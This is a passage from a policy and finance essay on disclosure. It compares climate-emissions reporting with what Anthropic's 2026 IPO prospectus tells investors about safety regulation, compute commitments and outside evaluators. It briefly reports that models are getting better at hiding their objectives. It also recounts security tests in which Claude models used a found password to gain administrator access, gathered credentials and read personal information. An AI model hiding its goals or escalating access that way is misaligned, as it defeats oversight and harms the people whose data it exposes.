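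The comparison was possible because a tonne of CO2 is the same at every plant and the plants reported in great detail. A rival cannot compare itself against a passage about how seriously the board takes climate change. The British law also helped mainly by making comparison easier, since it only required companies to add up figures that were already public and print the total in their annual reports. AI safety has no agreed unit like the tonne, which limits how far the same approach could work there.

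The disclosure law made a difference even though many companies already reported their emissions voluntarily. More than two-thirds of the British companies in the study had been sending emissions data to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects and scores the data, but there were no binding standards and companies could choose what to include. In Downar and colleagues' interpretation, the law ended this partial disclosure and put companies in a kind of "pillory" that gave them a reason to show improvement.

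Fear of later rules probably strengthened the effect. American plants cut emissions by about 5% more if their state's senators had a stronger record of voting for climate laws. When a state's senators became more favourable to such laws, emissions also fell, but only after the data had become public. States with such senators may also have greener customers or stricter local officials, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between rivals. It is still consistent with managers expecting a rule and wanting to avoid standing out when it came.

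Carney's theory depends on pressure from investors, but this is the part with the least evidence. Tomar found no strong sign of it. None of the 766 letters the EPA received about the largest category of emissions when it proposed the programme came from investors. Tomar (2023) wrote on Columbia Law School's blog that an SEC rule might still cut emissions in other ways, since other researchers' results were consistent with closer investor scrutiny. The British researchers think that investors, customers and employees may have pressed companies, but their data do not show which of these groups mattered.

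In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the American programme for most of the facilities it covers. Plants would then lose the figures they used to compare themselves with their rivals, and a federal carbon rule is also unlikely for now. If Tomar is right about what caused the emissions cuts, some plants would have less reason to keep reducing emissions, though they are unlikely to remove equipment they have already paid for.

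## What AI companies tell investors about safety rules

Mandatory climate reporting worked best when companies had to publish comparable figures. AI companies publish no such figures on how safety rules would affect them. The fullest account so far is the prospectus (Form S-1) that Anthropic filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO). In it, Anthropic describes the dangers of its technology at length and gives the size of its compute bills, but does not appear to estimate how a safety rule would affect its ability to pay them.

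### What Anthropic warns about

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, as Nolan reports, acknowledges that some of its staff share this concern. It also tells investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

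Because Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, a flaw in one model could pass into the next. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company acknowledging that it may notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress only after it has happened. Anthropic adds that if it cannot manage such risks, it may be less able to release its most capable models. This is the closest it comes in these passages to describing a stranded model.

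Some of the warnings are about events that have already happened, such as the four break-ins by Claude models during security tests. Mills describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

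Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most failures of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as ordinary engineering problems. The section's length doesn't show that it is candid, since many of its 94 pages cover standard subjects such as competition and lawsuits.

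Anthropic is more specific about politics, warning that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). That could mean investigations, rules applied to Anthropic but not its rivals, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company lists its open disputes with the US government, including the supply-chain label, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of the export controls that shut down Fable in June. It does not name President Trump, and it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

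Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic commits to hosting outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but treats limits on the pace of development as something the whole industry must adopt together. Investors who had read Amodei's September essay might have expected a promise to slow down. Mowshowitz also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. The draft SAFE AI Act could let a federal regulator ban fully automated AI research. That clause may matter more to Anthropic's shareholders than a cap on the size of training runs, because a ban would block the work the company says its future depends on.

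### Compute commitments of $900 billion

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so its exposure comes from contracts rather than buildings. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October the company had promised at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. An amended filing a week later raised it to $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. The increase may reflect new contracts, a wider count of commitments, or both.

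EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest of the $900.9 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. If the payments are spread evenly within each period and discounted at 10% a year, they are worth about $525 billion today.

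Anthropic's contracts differ in how firmly they bind the company. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Of its $895.4 billion in AI commitments, $213.8 billion, or about 24%, depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). Investors would need to know whether a new safety law counts as one of those conditions.

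Because Anthropic pays on delivery, which company bears the loss would depend on the rule. If a state bans new data centres and Amazon cannot build the promised capacity, Anthropic owes nothing for it and Amazon bears the cost of the unfinished site. If Congress caps training instead, Amazon can still deliver working servers, and Anthropic has to pay for them even if it has no permitted use for them.

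Anthropic has almost no matching commitments from its customers. Most can cut their use or leave at short notice, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. It is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering them lower prices.

### What a slowdown would do to Anthropic

Anthropic warns separately about weak demand and about regulation. Mills notes that if the company misses some payments, other lenders and suppliers could also declare a default, which could force it to repay debt sooner and cut off its access to compute. Amodei has said that the company plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile of expected growth, meaning it sees only about a 10% chance of slower growth. That scenario is a sales forecast, and it gives investors little information about the effect of a rule that stops the company from releasing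 better models.

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If a strict capability limit froze revenue at that rate until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in roughly $289 billion over that period. It also had $131 billion of cash before its IPO, raised $81 billion in the IPO, and planned to place another $26 billion of shares alongside it. If Anthropic could not get out of any of its contracts, paying the $451.6 billion of commitments would leave roughly $75 billion for more than four years of salaries and all other expenses. If revenue were a fifth lower, about $18 billion would be left.

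Anthropic could therefore probably survive a freeze, but not a freeze combined with a substantial loss of customers. The danger is greatest before 2031, because the later commitments average only about $30 billion a year. The estimate leaves out income from renting out spare compute, which might be large if only Anthropic's own work were restricted, but much smaller if every developer had spare capacity at once.

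The company could argue in court that a safety law had destroyed the purpose of its contracts, but American courts rarely accept this argument. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased a site in Beverly Hills in 1941 to sell new cars, and a few months later the government restricted new car sales because of the war. The California Supreme Court made him keep paying rent because he could have foreseen the restriction and the site still had other uses, especially as the landlords had offered to lower the rent and let him use it for any lawful business. An AI developer's servers would also have other uses, and a developer that has given investors 94 pages of warnings about regulation and other risks would struggle to call a new safety law unforeseeable.

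The filing also improves an earlier estimate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development. Research therefore made up about 80% of the combined spending, compared with the 71% suggested by OpenAI's 2024 spending. Under the same assumptions as before, a ban on all frontier training and experiments would destroy 55% of a typical site's value instead of 50%. This estimate may be somewhat too high if Anthropic counts free users' compute outside the cost of serving customers. Although the spending split covers only six months, it narrows the range of possible losses more than the entire risk section does.

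### What the other companies publish

OpenAI had filed for its own IPO by June, according to Parekh, who expects it to list next year. The filing does not appear to be public. US rules let a company submit a draft confidentially as long as it publishes the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, outsiders know its exposure mainly through the filings of its suppliers and investors.

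SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in its June IPO (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic has promised to buy compute from SpaceX, among other companies. A cap on frontier training could therefore hurt SpaceX's shareholders in two ways, by restricting xAI's models and by weakening Anthropic, a large customer. An investor measuring that exposure needs both companies' documents.

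CoreWeave, a neocloud, disclosed more about its contracts when it went public in March 2025. It reported that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, that 62% came from Microsoft, and that customers typically paid 15–25% of a contract's value in advance. It listed changing AI regulation as a risk but did not estimate the effect. Lenders could still infer that a safety rule would affect CoreWeave mainly through Microsoft, which had excellent credit. That has since changed as AI developers have become a larger part of its business.

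For more than two years before the H20 order of April 2025, Nvidia had warned investors that export controls might leave it with chips it could not sell. Outsiders could not have worked out the size of the loss from its risk factors. Nvidia still built up the stock of H20s that cost it $4.5 billion. It had good reason to accept the risk, because sales to China were worth far more than the write-down. Its shares fell about 7% the day after it announced the charge. The fall does not prove that investors had ignored the warnings, since the order turned a possible loss into a certain one.

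Companies that only use AI are even vaguer. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 American companies. The share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many passages were generic or said little about the company's response. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies reported a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% two years earlier. These percentages don't show how carefully companies have assessed their risks, because a company that copies a competitor's paragraph about AI counts as much as one that has studied its exposure.

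### What the law already requires

Under SEC rules, companies must describe the material factors that make their shares risky and should keep generic ones to a minimum. Generic risks must go at the end under their own heading, and a risk section longer than 15 pages needs a summary of no more than two pages. The rules don't require companies to quantify risks.

Another part of the same regulations requires management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. Management must also discuss the company's main cash requirements, which is why Anthropic publishes its compute commitments. The company itself judges whether a bill in Congress counts as a known uncertainty, and it can easily leave out a bill that the president would probably veto.

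In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that represents shareholders, recommended that companies disclose how they define "artificial intelligence", how the board oversees it, and, where material, how its use affects their operations and customers. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, was skeptical and argued that existing principles already cover new technologies. The SEC does not appear to have proposed a rule since. The disclosures would have helped investors in a bank or retailer that uses AI, but they would not cover what a training cap or a forced withdrawal would cost a developer.

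California's SB 53 has the opposite gap. Its disclosures are about danger to the public, so investors can learn something about how likely an accident is but nothing about the financial loss if the government reacts to one. Since January 2026, the law has required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

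Securities law could expose AI developers to much larger penalties than California can impose. Once a company has public shareholders, a false statement about safety can also be securities fraud. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after two crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. An AI developer that published a safety policy and secretly ignored it could face the same kind of case.

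### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators can check what companies write about themselves. On 15 October 2026, eleven days before it filed its prospectus, Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluation group METR had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

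OpenAI followed in mid-November with four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

A bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. But METR could be more useful to investors because it publishes, while US regulators keep their examiners' ratings secret, even from the bank's shareholders. If METR reported that a model was not safe to release, a shareholder could infer a delay and estimate its cost. The two programmes are weeks old, and neither was set up to answer financial questions.

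### Did investors take notice?

Investors did not appear to be put off by the prospectus. Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) and sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). Up to a fifth of the shares had been set aside for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The shares later fell below $83 during the wider sell-off in AI shares.

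None of this evidence can isolate the warnings' effect on the share price, because there was no earlier price to compare with the first one and the main warning was already public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had described the draft on 29 September. The effect might also be too small to detect. If investors saw a 5% chance of a rule that would halve Anthropic's value, the shares would be worth about $2 less, a quarter of the width of the proposed price range.

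When third-quarter figures showed slower growth, prediction market prices implied that Anthropic was worth about 4% less, according to Mowshowitz. Investors could enter those figures directly into a valuation model, which they could not do with a sentence about existential risk.

Shareholders who do worry have little formal power. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1* (2026) that its founders will hold a single special share carrying 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. A stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars.

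Votes at other companies suggest that many investors want more information. In 2024, proposals for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical rules it followed won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, but both failed. Those proposals were about using AI responsibly. Shareholders of frontier developers don't seem to have voted on any proposal about the cost of a strict safety rule, and the SEC's plan to restrict shareholder proposals would make such a vote harder to hold.

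### Has disclosure changed what the labs do?

Anthropic loosened its safety commitments before it had any public shareholders. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy links safety measures to the abilities of its models, and it included a promise to pause development if the models became too capable for the company to keep safe. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026 with published goals that the company grades itself against. Anthropic made the change openly, and Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given what competitors were doing.

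Public reporting therefore did not make Anthropic keep its most costly promise. It may even have discouraged such promises, because shareholders of a listed company can sue over a broken commitment, while missing a goal carries much less legal risk. Similarly, companies that volunteered climate information made vaguer commitments. Anthropic filed its draft prospectus about four months after the change, which fits this explanation, but Kaplan's explanation is enough to account for the change.

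The evidence since the IPO points mildly the other way, because Anthropic took two steps that its prospectus had not committed it to: the 14-day wait and the training delay of 30 November. Both steps cost little, but the company's policy still leaves the costlier decisions to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing the same risk.

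Sharma proposes a test of whether these safeguards can withstand commercial pressure. Before a launch is approved, the chief financial officer would model a 90-day delay, listing the compute bills and customer commitments that would continue and the effect on cash and executive pay. A company that has worked out how to pay for a delay is more likely to accept one. Sharma addresses the proposal to boards, but investors would learn more from the results than from additional risk warnings.

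Disclosure may change companies' behaviour faster through politics than through share prices. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that it was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. Investors can learn from the prospectus that Anthropic lobbies on AI rules, but it would be more useful to know which rules it expects to lose money under and whether it is lobbying against them.

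### Do long warnings only protect the company?

Sceptics see the 94 pages as legal protection. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement is materially misleading or leaves out something it should have included. The company can be liable even if it was careful. Courts also tend to dismiss claims about optimistic forecasts if specific warnings accompanied them. Leaving out a warning could cost the company billions, while adding an unnecessary one takes only a few lines. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, which makes the important ones hard to pick out.

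There is some evidence that companies disclose risks to protect themselves against lawsuits. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that companies facing a higher risk of lawsuits disclosed more risk factors. But these companies also updated the text more from year to year and wrote it more readably, which suggests that the warnings were not only legal protection.

Investors can also sue over some risk warnings. Facebook said in its 2016 annual report that other companies might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, because describing a past event as only a possibility can mislead. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without a ruling. The case gives companies a reason to disclose past incidents in detail, as Anthropic did in its account of the four break-ins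 by its own models.

Investors can learn, at least collectively, from the risk factors that companies disclose. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies exposed to more risk wrote more about it, that they concentrated on the kinds of risk they faced, and that share prices responded. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, showed that shares in companies that changed the wording of their reports later earned lower returns than shares in those that did not, particularly when the changes were in the risk section. Investors seem to have missed the significance of the changes until the bad news arrived.

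The section does contain information, though the sceptics are right about why it is so long. A warning identifies a risk but doesn't help readers estimate S, the loss if the risk materialises. Readers also have no earlier version to compare with a first prospectus, so the changes in Anthropic's next annual report may be more informative than the prospectus itself.

### A disclosure that would help

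To estimate what a safety rule would cost a developer, investors need to know how the company divides its compute between final training runs, other research and serving customers. They also need to know how much compute it could cancel or sublet if a new law barred part of that work, and how much it would still owe. Finally, they need its expected loss under rules defined by someone outside the company. The developer already has all of this information.

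Suppose a developer takes in $60 billion a year and spends $50 billion on compute: $4 billion on final training runs, $26 billion on other research and $20 billion on serving customers. If a law stops it from using some capacity, it can cancel a quarter of that capacity and sublet the rest at half price. Its best model brings in $12 billion a year, and customers would replace it with an older model at half the cost. A model about to be released would add $12 billion a year. The developer's report could include a table like this.

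| Rule, in force for one year | Compute barred | Paid for unused compute | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new model waits 90 days for approval | None | None | $3 billion |
| Government withdraws the best model | None | None | $6 billion |
| Cap on final training runs | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | Little in the first year |
| Ban on all frontier training and research | $30 billion | $11 billion | Little in the first year |

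The example omits the value of future models, which would matter more the longer a ban lasted. Investors can still apply their own probabilities to it. One who thinks a withdrawal order has a 10% chance can subtract $600 million, and one who thinks a ban is impossible can ignore the last row. If the developer could neither cancel nor sublet anything, a ban would leave it paying $30 billion for unused compute, nearly three times as much as in the example. The exit terms account for that difference, and they are the part that companies now describe least.

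A regulator should choose the scenarios, because otherwise each company would pick rules it could survive. Bank stress tests work this way. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks against the same severe recession and published each bank's results. Ten needed a combined $75 billion of extra capital. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but learned something new from the size of the shortfalls. Similarly, AI investors probably know that a cap on training would hurt Anthropic more than Microsoft, but not by how much.

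Developers would object that reporting how they split their compute reveals their strategy to rivals, but Anthropic's accounts already disclose much of this, and a company could report broad categories a few months late. A more serious problem is that developers would have to guess how customers and competitors would respond, and could choose flattering guesses. Publishing the assumptions beside the results would limit this, since analysts could substitute their own. The SEC could start with guidance on how its existing rule on known uncertainties applies to AI legislation, much as it did for climate change in 2010, but it is trying to withdraw its climate rule and seems unlikely to issue such guidance soon. Large lenders can demand the same table without waiting for the SEC, before they finance the next data centre.
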